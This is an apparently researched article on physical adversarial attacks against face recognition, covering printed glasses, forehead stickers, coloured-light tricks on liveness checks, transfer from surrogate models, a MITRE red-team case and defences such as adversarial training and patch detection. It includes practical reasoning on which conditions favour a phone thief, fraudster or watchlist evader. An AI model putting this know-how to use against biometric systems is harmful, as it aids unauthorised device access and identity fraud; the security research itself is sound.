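Each pixel adds about 361 to this sum in a chessboard of black and white pixels, but only about 1.4 in a smooth gradient that brightens by one level per pixel in both directions. Slight camera blur turns the chessboard an even grey but leaves the gradient almost unchanged. Smooth patterns also look more like ordinary coloured plastic.

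The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and every colour on a list of printable ones, so the result is zero if the colour is on the list. If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.8 would score 0 and a pixel of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so Sharif and colleagues measured how requested colours came out and corrected for the shift separately.

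Later attacks modelled the whole change from file to photograph. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) did this with a learned colour model. Its stickers achieved significantly better similarity scores, in both dodging and impersonation, than AdvHat, an earlier attack that uses a printed patch on a hat. The new attack also used a different optimiser, so the improvement can't be attributed to the colour model alone.

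The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. If they are too low, the pattern fools the model as a digital file but not after printing. If they are too high, the glasses are smooth and printable but don't fool the model. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods for hiding a face's identity, describes one attack that delays the smoothness penalty, which helps the optimisation converge.

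### What the printed glasses achieved

In the digital tests of *Accessorize to a Crime*, the program could change only the glasses. Dodging succeeded in every attempt on all three models. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the models trained to recognise 10 and 143 people, and in 91.67% of attempts on the model trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities.

For the physical tests, three of the researchers wore glasses that cost about 22 cents a pair to print. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 pictures. The researchers had full access to the two smaller models and had trained both to recognise the wearers.

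In five of the six dodging tests, the glasses worked in at least 97% of the pictures. In the sixth, the standard frames failed in every picture. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate glasses with this wearer, the only one of the ten people in its training photographs who wore them. Larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, raised his success rate to 80%.

Impersonation results varied much more. The researchers first counted an attempt as successful if the target was the most probable person, and then only if that probability also exceeded a threshold (0.85 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger). At these thresholds, the models still accepted about 92% of genuine pictures.

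| Wearer | Target | People known to the model | Success without threshold | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | Wearer C | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C | Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| B | Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The average success rate is 68% without a threshold and 54% with one, compared with 100% for the same two models in the digital tests. With the threshold, perhaps only the first pair of glasses came close to 54%. Two pairs worked every time and two never did, so the average is a poor guide to how any one pair performed. Sharif and colleagues suggested that a success rate of one in six might be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts, but with the threshold on, the two pairs that failed would not have opened such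 a door in any of the pictures taken.

Computing a pattern took up to about 4.4 hours on a laptop, which is well within the 48 hours a phone thief has, if the thief already has the phone's face recognition model. The task was also easier than matching a phone's owner, because the models only had to choose among 10 or 143 known people. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of face attacks, the AdvHat researchers later showed that these glasses did not work against the best recognition models of the time.

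### Searching among realistic faces

The program could adjust nearly 10,000 values on the glasses, three for each of 3,260 pixels. With so many values to adjust, it can find patterns that exploit peculiarities of one model that other models may not share. An attacker who has only a surrogate model can't tell whether a pattern depends on such peculiarities.

One way to restrict the search is to use a generator G, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The pattern p in the objective becomes G(z), and the program adjusts z, which in many generators has only a few hundred entries. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) used this method to design glasses, with a generator trained on pictures of real ones.

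If the generator produces faces or parts of faces, the restriction also tends to help transfer. Separately trained recognition models may respond quite differently to a patch of coloured noise, because no training photograph contained anything like it. But they all had to learn how eyes, eyebrows and noses differ between people, so a pattern that looks like part of a face affects what the models have in common. *Face De-Identification* describes this as narrowing the gap between the responses of the surrogate and the target. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports better transfer for a related attack by Yang and colleagues (covered in a later section), which adjusts the coefficients of a 3D face model. However, the smaller space may contain no pattern strong enough to fool even the surrogate.

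An attack that edits a face realistically may still owe its success partly to invisible noise. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined DiffPrivate, an attack that uses a generative model to edit faces, for instance to change their apparent age or expression. Its success fell significantly after JPEG compression, which removes faint noise but hardly affects a changed expression. They concluded that DiffPrivate adds invisible noise along with the visible edits. Such an attack would probably lose much of its strength in front of a camera, as Kurakin's iterative examples did.

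### Training a model on the attacks

A defender can use the same objective to make the model harder to fool. In adversarial training, the model's weights θ solve

min over θ of max over p of L(f_θ(x′), y)

where y is the person's true identity and L is the recognition error. For each training picture, a program first searches for the pattern that makes the error as large as possible, which is a dodging attack. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked picture. The search makes training slow, since an attack of ten steps requires roughly ten times as much extra computation as an attack of one.

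A model trained this way learns to resist the attacks used in training, so the choice of p matters. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used rectangles filled with adversarial patterns as a simple stand-in for stickers and accessories. The method is called defence against occlusion attacks (DOA). *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition, credits it with an 80% improvement in robustness against adversarial glasses, even though glasses are not rectangular. In *FACESEC*'s own tests, the defence failed against patterned face masks. Kilany and Mahfouz write that adversarial training in general has the same weakness, protecting against specific attacks while others still get through.

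*StyleAT* extends adversarial training to edits of the whole face. Shapira and colleagues built a fast attack, BoundStyle, that changes a face's latent code by a limited amount. They retrained two recognition models on clean pictures, on pictures edited by a weakened version of BoundStyle, and on edited pictures with added pixel noise. They tested mainly against an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the defence.

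In the best settings, the training raised accuracy under attack by 28.6% against BoundStyle and by 46.3% against DiffPrivate, which the models had not been trained on. Defences designed for other attacks raised accuracy against BoundStyle by at most 6.0%. The tests used 216 and 156 pairs of photographs. The attackers submitted image files and mainly tried to avoid being recognised, so the gains may not apply to glasses worn in front of a camera or to impersonation.

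*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested a different digital attack on several adversarially trained face models. One model was vulnerable and the others resisted. Adversarial training can therefore help against attacks its designers did not foresee, but a buyer can't assume it will.

### Finding the patch

Other defences leave the recognition model unchanged and look for the pattern in the picture. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes several methods that find a suspicious area and cover it or paint over it. LGS looks for abrupt changes between pixels, Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy (a measure of disorder), and SAC uses a network trained to outline patches.

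Some detectors test how a region of the image affects the model's decision. According to Wang and colleagues, SentiNet cuts out the region that most influenced the decision and pastes it onto clean images. If the model misclassifies those images too, SentiNet flags the region as malicious. This works well against a patch that fools the model on any picture, but it may miss glasses whose pattern was computed for a single wearer. Another method, designed for faces, compares the suspicious picture with a reference photograph of the person, which makes an added accessory stand out.

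A detector for a phone also has to tolerate ordinary accessories. If it wrongly rejected 1% of genuine attempts, an owner who unlocks the phone 50 times a day would have a false alarm every two days on average, even though most owners would never face an attacker. Shapira and colleagues raise a similar objection to rejecting all edited pictures, because many people use beauty filters for harmless reasons.

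Detectors that do well against existing patches often fail against an attacker who knows about them. This attacker can add another term to the objective, λ₃ · L_det, which measures how strongly the detector flags the pattern, and then search for a pattern that fools both the recogniser and the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ran such tests on systems that find objects in pictures. The attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but had little effect on another, PAD. According to the paper, the defences that held up relied on complex or random elements, or on properties that a patch needs in order to work.

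The attackers bypassed LGS by adding a smoothness term to their objective. Physical attacks on face recognition usually include such a term already, so that the pattern survives being printed and photographed. Their designers might therefore get past a defence like LGS without knowing it was there.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) notes that defences are vulnerable to patches unlike those they were designed for, and that few shared collections of patches exist for testing them. The paper on spectral decomposition adds that, to its authors' knowledge, researchers had tested all earlier defences against physical attacks only on patches. Such tests give little evidence of how well a defence works against make-up or a pattern that covers the whole face.

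### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern within stated limits can change the answer, including patterns nobody has invented yet. Knowing the defence therefore doesn't help an attacker who stays within those limits.

PatchCleanser, one of the best-known defences for image classifiers, covers parts of the picture. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks, at least one of which will completely hide the patch wherever it is. The system classifies the picture under each mask and uses a second round of masks to settle disagreements. If the classifier gives the right answer for a clean picture under every pair of masks, no patch up to the assumed size can make the system misclassify that picture. The newer *MRCert* (2026) also uses masks, while *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite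 Relaxation* (2026) approximates the verification problem mathematically.

There appears to be no published certificate of this kind for patches on faces. Wang and colleagues found that researchers had rarely applied certified defences to face recognition, and suggested that this might be because the models are complex and face images are detailed. The certificate that *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes for a face model covers only perturbations up to a certain overall size. It suits faint noise across the whole picture, but glasses make large changes to a small area and can easily exceed the limit.

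Masking is also poorly suited to faces. Glasses cover only 6.5% of the picture, but they stretch across most of the face, so a single rectangle that hides them also hides both eyes. The recogniser would have to identify people reliably from the rest of the face, at a threshold strict enough to reject strangers.

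## What distance, angle, light and camera processing do to an attack

Even on a system with no defence, a pattern changes before it reaches the recognition model. Sharif and colleagues tested their printed glasses at one distance in one room. Different conditions, such as those for a phone in a dark bar or a camera above a station entrance, can remove part of the pattern or alter it. Many of these conditions also make ordinary recognition less reliable, which makes it harder to impersonate someone but easier to avoid being recognised.

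### Distance

How much of a pattern a camera can record depends first on how many pixels the face covers:

pixels across the face = f × W / D

W is the width of the face, D is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. The width of the picture and the field of view determine f:

f = (picture width / 2) / tan(field of view / 2)

Suppose a camera takes pictures 2,000 pixels wide through a lens that covers 70 degrees. Then f is 1,000 / tan 35°, or about 1,428 pixels. The table uses this value for a face 15 cm wide and assumes the face fills the 112-pixel crop the recognition model receives.

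| Distance | Pixels across the face | Smallest detail that reaches the model | Distinct pixels across a 1 cm glasses rim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cm | 612 | 1.3 mm | 7.5 |
| 1 m | 214 | 1.3 mm | 7.5 |
| 1.9 m | 112 | 1.3 mm | 7.5 |
| 5 m | 43 | 3.5 mm | 2.9 |
| 10 m | 21 | 7.0 mm | 1.4 |

At 35 cm, the camera records far more detail than the model uses. Alignment shrinks the face from 612 pixels across to 112, so each pixel of the crop blends about 30 sensor pixels and covers 1.3 mm of the face. Stripes narrower than that merge into an even colour, however sharp the printer and lens are. Beyond about 1.9 m, the face spans fewer than 112 pixels on the sensor, so the sensor limits the detail instead. At 5 m, the system has to enlarge a 43-pixel face to fill the crop, which adds no detail.

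Even close to the camera, an attacker gains nothing from a very fine pattern, because the detail is lost when the system shrinks the image to the model's input size. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) designed patches for a phone screen, which has many more pixels than the face crop. They optimised each patch at high resolution but reduced it to the scale of the models' 112-pixel input before computing the score, so the optimisation accounted for the lost detail.

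An attack pattern covers fewer sensor pixels as the face moves away from the camera. Glasses that cover 6.5% of the crop occupy about 815 of its 12,544 pixels. At 5 m, though, the whole face occupies about 1,850 sensor pixels, and the glasses about 120 of them. With so few independent values, the pattern is less able to move the embedding in a chosen direction.

These distances depend on the camera. A sensor with twice as many pixels across would record 86 pixels at 5 m, and the original sensor would record 170 with a lens that covers only 20 degrees. A person in the street usually can't tell which lens a camera has. As someone walks towards the illustrated camera, from 10 m away to 1.5 m, their face grows from 21 pixels to 143. A dodger's pattern therefore also has to work when the picture has more detail than the system's model can use.

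Low resolution weakens adversarial patterns, but it also raises the false match rate, so an operator who wants few false alarms has to reject very small pictures or wait for better ones.

There is little direct evidence on how an attack's success falls with distance, because most experiments use a single distance. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* kept the camera 50 cm from the face. The FaceAdv attack in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) optimised stickers over simulated pictures with varying distance, angle and brightness. Its success rate in physical tests was about 50% higher than that of glasses from Adversarial Generative Nets. But the stickers also had a different design from the glasses, so the result doesn't show how much the simulated distances contributed.

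### Angle, pose and expression

When a flat patch turns away from the camera by an angle θ, foreshortening shrinks its recorded width to cos θ of its full width. The patch keeps 97% of its width at 15 degrees, 87% at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees, so small turns narrow it only slightly.

But a face is curved, so when the head turns, different parts of an accessory change width by different amounts in the picture. If the head were a cylinder, with each outer end of a pair of glasses 50 degrees round from the front, a 15-degree turn would narrow the far end by about a third and widen the near end by about a quarter. At 40 degrees, the far end would disappear behind the face. The pattern would then have different proportions from the one the attacker computed, and part of it would be missing.

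Alignment can't correct for a turned head, because the tip of the nose moves sideways relative to the eyes and no rotation or scaling of a flat picture moves it back. An accessory can also make the detector misplace a landmark. An error of two pixels in the crop shifts the pattern by 2.7 mm on the face, which is enough to spoil any detail only one or two pixels wide.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, measured these effects in a simulator because volunteers can't repeat a pose exactly. The simulator builds a 3D face from one photograph, adds the adversarial accessory to its surface and renders new pictures. They simulated 200 people, each at 30 pitch (nodding) angles and 30 yaw (turning) angles between −15 and 15 degrees, and under 20 lighting directions. Another 108 pictures per person combined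 the three factors, bringing the total to 37,600.

The table gives success rates for impersonation glasses when the attacker had white-box access to an ArcFace model. The simplest attack did not account for physical conditions, and EOT (expectation over transformation) averaged over changes to a flat picture. GenAP searched among the outputs of a face generator. Face3DAdv, the researchers' own attack, also used a generator but averaged over poses and lighting of the 3D face.

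| Attack | Pitch | Yaw | Light | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical conditions | 75.65% | 89.63% | 94.81% | 48.45% |
| EOT | 86.58% | 99.63% | 99.29% | 73.73% |
| GenAP | 86.39% | 99.03% | 99.33% | 68.68% |
| Face3DAdv | 94.39% | 99.90% | 99.95% | 84.08% |

Nodding weakened the attacks more than turning the head did, and light from the side weakened them least. Expectation over transformation (EOT) lost almost nothing to head turning or side light on its own, but failed in more than a quarter of the pictures that combined the conditions. A test that varies one factor at a time shows which factor matters most, but it overestimates how well an attack works when they all vary.

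The researchers also tested rotation and distortion of the flat picture, such as a simple perspective effect. EOT and Face3DAdv succeeded in at least 98% of these tests when the attacker had access to the recognition model, this time CosFace. Published success under "rotation" may therefore refer to rotation of a flat picture, which is a much easier condition for an attack than a turning head.

Varying all three factors at once made impersonation harder but dodging easier. With the simplest glasses, computed on ArcFace and tested on CosFace, impersonation success fell from about 9–11% of pictures when one factor varied to 3% when all three did, while dodging success rose from 60–70% to 85%. Pose and light had presumably already lowered the similarity between two pictures of the same person, so the pattern had to lower it less. Some of those faces might have gone unrecognised without any glasses,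 and the success rate doesn't separate out those cases.

Yang and colleagues checked the simulator with five volunteers, who wore 3D-printed adversarial glasses and reproduced some of the poses and lighting. Against CosFace, Face3DAdv succeeded in about 65% of pictures with varying pitch, 69% with varying yaw and 72% with varying light. GenAP reached 42%, 54% and 58% under the same conditions. Both attacks succeeded least often with varying pitch and most often with varying light, as in the simulator, but five people are too few to calibrate the simulator's percentages.

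*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* controlled pose differently, by moving the camera on a rail around ten people who sat still with printed stickers on their foreheads. The camera moved up to 5 degrees to each side and 2 degrees up and down. The researchers photographed the people under three levels of light and with four expressions (neutral, happy, sad and mouth open), for a total of 5,880 pictures. They had white-box access to the ArcFace model and reported similarity scores instead of success rates, so that the choice of threshold would not affect the results.

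With a neutral expression and normal light, the stickers from the new attack, PadvFace, lowered the average similarity to the wearer's own face from 0.92 to 0.31. In impersonation, they raised the average similarity to the chosen victim from 0.09 to 0.30. Whether those changes are enough depends on the product's match threshold. Judged by their average scores, nine of the ten dodgers would have escaped recognition at the 0.35 threshold of *City Sentinel*, and three of the ten impersonators would have been matched to their victims, with a fourth scoring exactly 0.35. At the 0.72 threshold of *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*, all ten dodgers would have escaped and every impersonator would have failed, since the highest impersonation average was 0.46.

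These conditions were mild. At 5 degrees, foreshortening narrows a patch by less than half a percent. The test is much closer to someone holding a phone straight in front of their face than to someone walking under a ceiling camera.

Facial expression also affected the attacks. When one impersonator wore a sticker computed only for neutral faces, the average score fell from 0.37 with a neutral face to 0.22 with a sad one. With a sticker that also accounted for expression and light, the score fell less, from 0.40 to 0.31. For a dodger, an open mouth raised the score from 0.50 to 0.65, which partly undid the attack. A forehead sticker has to work together with the rest of the face, and the wearer can't hold every muscle still for long, although someone trying to unlock a phone needs to do so only for a moment.

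Both groups of researchers found that some conditions are harder than others. Face3DAdv therefore spends more of its computation on the poses and lighting where the pattern currently does worst, while PadvFace starts with easy conditions and gradually adds hard ones, because optimising for all of them from the start can get stuck on a poor solution. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, favouring the hard conditions gained at most 2.3 percentage points over treating all conditions equally, so which conditions are simulated probably matters more than their order or weight.

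Cao and colleagues lit printed photographs with coloured light and found that the attack worked much less well from an angle, even though a flat print has no curvature and can't hide part of itself. Moving the camera 30 degrees to one side roughly halved the success rate of their best fixed colour against the whole test system, and cut the rates for two other colours from 64% to 35% and from 52% to 24%. The image quality score also fell with all three colours, which helps explain why the later stages rejected more pictures. But when the researchers moved the camera, they also moved the light square to the print, where reflections were strongest, so some of the loss may come from glare.

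### Light

For a matt surface and a simplified camera, the value recorded in each colour channel is

value = exposure × light × reflectance

up to a maximum of 255. Suppose two greys on a sticker reflect 60% and 80% of the light, and the camera records them as 150 and 200. At half the light, the values are 75 and 100, and the difference between them shrinks from 50 to 25, while noise becomes relatively stronger. At twice the light, both values exceed the maximum, so the camera records 255 for each and the pattern vanishes.

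Automatic exposure corrects the overall brightness, but it can't correct a shadow that crosses the face. If one side receives a quarter as much light as the other, the photo will have either a dark half or a washed-out half. A coloured lamp multiplies red, green and blue by different amounts. White balance, the camera's correction for coloured light, can reverse this if one lamp lights the whole face, but a window on one side and a lamp on the other need different corrections. On a glossy print, glare adds the same white light to dark and bright parts, which reduces the pattern's contrast.

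A phone screen produces its own light, so it can be much brighter or darker than the skin near it. As a rough calculation, skin that reflects 40% of the light has a brightness of about 38 candelas per square metre under office lighting of 300 lux. A screen at 500 candelas per square metre would be 13 times as bright, and a camera that set its exposure for the face would record much of the screen as plain white. In sunlight of 50,000 lux, the skin would reach about 6,400 candelas per square metre, and the same screen would look almost black. The user can dim the screen indoors but can't raise it to match the sun, so a screen can suit a dim room and fail outdoors. Leonenkova and colleagues count adjustable brightness among the advantages of a screen, but they did not vary the light in their trials.

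In tests of PadvFace, the level of light had less effect than expression. The researchers measured three dodgers and three impersonators, whose stickers they had computed for normal light only. No average score changed by more than 0.06 under the darker and brighter settings. However, their ring-shaped lamp stood directly in front of the face, so it cast no strong side shadows and produced no mixture of colours. More recently, *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* reported that a forehead patch's misidentification rates differed by at most five percentage points between indoor and outdoor light.

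Colour errors begin at the printer, and the PadvFace experiments included a small test of how much predicting them helps. The researchers printed and photographed a colour chart, trained a network to reproduce the change in colours, and used it when optimising the attack. This lowered the similarity score by a further 0.03 to 0.07 for three people trying to avoid recognition. An attacker who knows the printer and the light can therefore recover some of the effectiveness lost to colour errors, but the network might no longer be accurate under light of a different colour.

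Light can also be the attack itself. Cao and colleagues used coloured light to get prints past a liveness check, and they simulated changes in brightness, glare, angle and blur when searching for the colours. Under ordinary light, only 7% of the prints passed. Coloured light worked best at 60 cm, because closer prints produced dazzling reflections and farther ones came out too dark. The attack therefore works only within a range of lighting conditions, but someone who sets up the scene alone and can take many pictures can easily reach that range.

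The same researchers found that commercial products can reject such a scene before judging the face. One of the two companies' systems was very sensitive to lighting and often refused coloured pictures before they reached the liveness model. The systems also required the picture to include the area around the face, which revealed the edges of the paper. These checks probably partly explain why the attack did worse on the two products than in the laboratory. They can reject a picture because it doesn't look like a normal selfie, without detecting the adversarial pattern.

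Visible light and colour may have much less effect on a system that compares infrared pictures, but *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) describes patches designed to attack such systems.

### Camera processing

An image signal processor (ISP) turns a sensor's raw measurements into a colour picture before a recognition model receives it. Each point on most sensors measures only red, green or blue, so the ISP fills in the missing colours. It also adjusts the white balance, removes noise and sharpens edges, and the device may then compress the result. According to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), the components of a hardware ISP are proprietary and their behaviour is unknown to the user. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the recognition model may therefore still not know exactly what picture it will receive.

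The camera's noise removal smooths small variations, including the attacker's. Sharpening exaggerates edges and can strengthen or distort an adversarial pattern. JPEG compression stores a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each. The 43-pixel face at 5 m is little more than five blocks wide, so compression can remove much of the little detail the sensor recorded.

Movement during the exposure adds blur. The distance an image moves across the sensor is

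blur in pixels = f × speed × exposure time / D

A person crossing the illustrated camera's view at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm during a 1/50-second exposure. At a distance of 5 m, that blurs the image by 8 pixels, almost a fifth of the width of the face. A hand shaking at 5 cm per second while holding a phone moves only 1 mm in the same time, less than one pixel of the model's crop. Walking straight towards a camera also causes much less blur than walking across its view.

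In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), Phan, Mannan and Heide isolated the effect of the image signal processor (ISP). They displayed 1,000 photographs of everyday objects on a monitor, captured them with one camera and passed the raw data through four ISPs: two hardware chips of the kind used in cars and two simple programs. The same type of image classifier, adjusted slightly to the processors' output, then labelled the pictures. For each ISP, they computed faint changes to the raw data that would produce a chosen wrong label.

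These changes succeeded in 93.5% and 94.4% of cases on the chip for which the researchers had computed them. When they sent the same altered data through the other processors, only 14.5% to 39.7% of the pictures were misclassified, even though any wrong label counted as a success this time. One chip visibly suppressed the changes in dark parts of a picture, while the other processors kept them.

The two simple programs allow a rare measurement of how a single processing step affects an attack. Both filled in the missing colours, but only one then applied a noise filter. An attack computed without the filter succeeded in 98.2% of cases when the filter was absent, but in only 40.4% when it was added. An attack computed with the filter succeeded in 97.3% of cases when the filter was present and 94.3% when it was removed. Noise removal is thus a strong obstacle only to an attacker who leaves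 it out of the calculation.

The lens can affect an attack as much as the electronics do. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues added the pattern to the picture shown on the monitor, so that it passed through a real lens. They compared two lenses, using the same ISP and classifier with both. A pattern designed to work through only one of the lenses succeeded on about 90% of pictures taken through that lens and affected less than 10% of those taken through the other.

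These experiments used faint patterns, chips for vehicles and a classifier of everyday objects, so their percentages don't apply to glasses in front of a phone. Stronger, coarser changes should survive processing better. Cao and colleagues' results with coloured light support this. Most of their pictures came from an iPhone, but an Android phone gave broadly similar results, with 75% to 95% of prints passing the liveness check at distances under 60 cm. Colour spread evenly over a whole face has no fine detail for a noise filter to remove.

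Visible patches can still depend on the camera. Wei (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, studied patches that stop software from detecting a person. In one scene photographed with six devices, an older patch hid the person only from a Samsung phone. Wei trained new patches against a simulated image signal processor (ISP) while a second program kept changing the ISP's settings to make the patches fail. These patches worked across two cameras and four smartphones. Hiding a person from a detector is easier than impersonating someone, so a patch meant to unlock a phone may be more sensitive to the camera than these were.

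Showing a patch on a screen avoids printing errors but not camera errors. Leonenkova and colleagues expected smoothness to matter less on a screen, so they tested patches made with and without the total variation penalty, which favors smooth patches. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths in front of a commercial face recognition camera, for a total of 125 trials per method. The smooth patches prevented recognition in 56% of trials, and the patches made without the penalty did so in 48%. The difference could be chance, since there were few trials and many repeated the same patch. But the result doesn't support the idea that smoothness is unnecessary on a screen, and there is good reason to doubt it, because the lens, the ISP and the crop still blend pixels.

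*All You Need is RAW* proposes using camera processing as a defence, since it can destroy patterns that an attacker computed without it. This should help most against faint noise and against attackers who don't know the camera. However, Phan and colleagues trained a network to imitate each hardware chip by comparing its inputs with its outputs, then used the imitation to compute gradients. The defence is therefore less promising for a mass-produced phone, because an attacker can buy another of the same model and collect pictures from its ordinary camera. It is harder to find out whether those pictures match what the face unlock software receives, because face unlock may use a different sensor or different processing.

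### Who controls the scene

A phone thief can choose a quiet room, soft light, a distance of 35 cm and a straight view of the face. Most researchers have tested their patterns in similar conditions. A person passing a fixed camera controls almost none of them, because the operator has chosen the lens, the height and usually the light, and the weather also affects the picture. In Yang and colleagues' simulator, Face3DAdv glasses computed on ArcFace fooled CosFace in 47% of pictures when only the light varied and in 20% when pose and light varied together. An impersonator who can keep their head straight therefore more than doubles the chance of success, at least for that pair of models.

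A fraudster opening an account has even more freedom than the thief, because the fraudster often chooses the device as well as the room and can practise with both. An intruder at a door terminal can stand at a convenient distance but has to use the terminal's camera and the corridor's lighting.

A passer-by trying to avoid recognition has the least control over conditions but the easiest goal. Turned heads, shadows and blur lower the score of a genuine match, so conditions that would ruin an impersonation can help the passer-by. The operator can remove this advantage with good lighting and a camera at face height. The passer-by also has to avoid a match in every usable frame, whereas a thief needs to succeed in only one. *Adversarial Camouflage* tested painted face patterns in high-quality images under consistent light, and describes these conditions as much harder for the attack than ordinary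 street pictures. The patterns moved the similarity scores clearly towards the threshold, but not always past it.

Choosing the conditions helps the thief only if the phone accepts them. Face ID requires open eyes directed at the device, so the thief can't hide the eye area behind an opaque pattern or turn away to reduce glare. Its infrared picture and projected dots also use the phone's own light, which the thief can't control by changing the lamps in the room. A product like the one that rejected coloured pictures would also reject the light that an attack needs.

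The thief also doesn't know which of the permitted conditions is best. In a laboratory, researchers can compare dozens of angles and light levels because they see the score after each picture. The thief sees only that the phone stayed locked, and on an iPhone has five tries to find a combination of distance, pose and light that works. Practising on an identical phone would help with the camera and the lighting, but less with the match, because that phone doesn't hold the owner's stored face unless the thief can enrol a convincing copy.

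## Attacking a system whose model is hidden

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute an adversarial pattern on a surrogate model and rely on it also working against the target, send the target many inputs and use its answers, or recover a model from software on a phone. Queries help much more if the target returns a similarity score than if it only accepts or refuses. A thief learns almost nothing from a phone that stays locked, so the thief has to develop the pattern on another system.

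| Route | What the attacker needs | Who can use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a surrogate | A public model and, for impersonation, a photograph of the target person | All four attackers described earlier | The hidden model may respond differently |
| Queries that return scores | An interface that reports similarity | A fraudster or intruder with an account at the company that supplies the target's face matching | Rate limits and fees |
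| Queries that return yes or no | Repeated tries with a visible result | A fraudster who can reapply, or an intruder at an unguarded door | The number of tries |
| A recovered model | A copy of the app or device software that contains it | A fraudster whose target app matches faces on the phone, or a thief who has studied the same type of phone | Encryption and secure hardware |

A person avoiding a watchlist gets no answers from street cameras and usually can't obtain their software, which leaves only transfer.

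### Why a pattern transfers

An attacker can train a surrogate on representative data, train it to imitate the target's answers, or use a public pre-trained model, according to the *Create Proxy AI Model* entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. For face recognition, a public model may be very close to the target. *Invisible Mask* (2018) argued that app developers rarely train their own models and instead embed well-known ones or buy them from specialists. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) reported, citing engineers, that ten companies supplied over 80% of mainstream face recognition products. Those observations are old, but the two camera designs from 2026 described earlier both use ArcFace, so a surrogate may still be the same network as the target.

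Separately trained models also tend to learn similar features, because their makers often use overlapping collections of photographs, losses that arrange faces by angle, and crops aligned in the same way. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) compared ten face verification models that differed in training data and network design. A rotation or another linear transformation was enough to make one model's embeddings directly comparable with another's, with little loss of accuracy.

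A rotation changes the numbers in an embedding but leaves the angles between embeddings as they were. If A(x) and B(x) are two models' embeddings of a picture x, and B(x) = R A(x) for some rotation R, then

B(x) · B(y) = (R A(x)) · (R A(y)) = A(x) · A(y)

A pattern that fooled one model would also fool another if both gave every pair of pictures the same score. Real models agree only approximately, and McNeely-White and colleagues measured that agreement on ordinary photographs. The agreement is probably weakest on the inputs an optimiser finds, because it searches for inputs to which the surrogate responds unusually.

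This disagreement weakens impersonation more than it weakens dodging. Suppose the wearer's embedding without the pattern has length 1 and is at right angles to the target person's. On the surrogate, the pattern adds a vector of length 3 that points at the target. On the hidden model, it adds a vector of the same length, with 1 unit pointing at the target and the rest in an unrelated direction. The resulting embedding has length √10, or about 3.16, on both models.

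| | Surrogate | Hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the wearer's own face | 1/3.16 = 0.32 | 1/3.16 = 0.32 |
| Similarity to the target person | 3/3.16 = 0.95 | 1/3.16 = 0.32 |

At a threshold of 0.35, the wearer avoids recognition on both models but passes as the target only on the surrogate. A push in a random direction would help an impersonator even less, because in 512 dimensions its similarity to any given face is typically only about 0.04, positive or negative.

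In Yang and colleagues' simulator, the simplest glasses computed on ArcFace let the wearer dodge recognition by CosFace far more often than impersonate someone else.

An attacker can depend less on one surrogate by minimising the average loss over several. A pattern that fools five models is less likely to exploit a peculiarity of any one of them. However, *FACESEC* points out that recognition systems differ in robustness because their training data and architectures differ, so success on one set of surrogates doesn't guarantee success on a particular product.

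### MITRE's test of a commercial service

The *Case Studies Page* of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning describes how a red team at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, used transfer against a commercial face identification service. A red team attacks systems with permission in order to test them. The testers used a valid account to find out whom the service could identify. They built a surrogate from open-source data and optimised a patch on it with expectation over transformation. They then submitted input containing the patch through the service's programming interface, and the service made the specific misidentification they wanted.

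PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces a later version of the record and dates the exercise to 2020. The result is notable because it was a targeted error by a commercial system with a hidden model. But the published description doesn't identify the service or mention a liveness check. It also gives no success rate, so the patch may have worked reliably or only once in many attempts. An intruder at a door would not normally have an account that shows who is enrolled and accepts test pictures.

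Companies also commission private tests. *Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems*, a note by a participant, describes a confidential project by the firm Advai on one of the UK's most widely deployed verification platforms. Public evidence therefore probably leaves out a good deal of what vendors know, favourable or not. A later section covers published tests of 3D-printed patches on commercial services.

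### A forehead patch computed from scores

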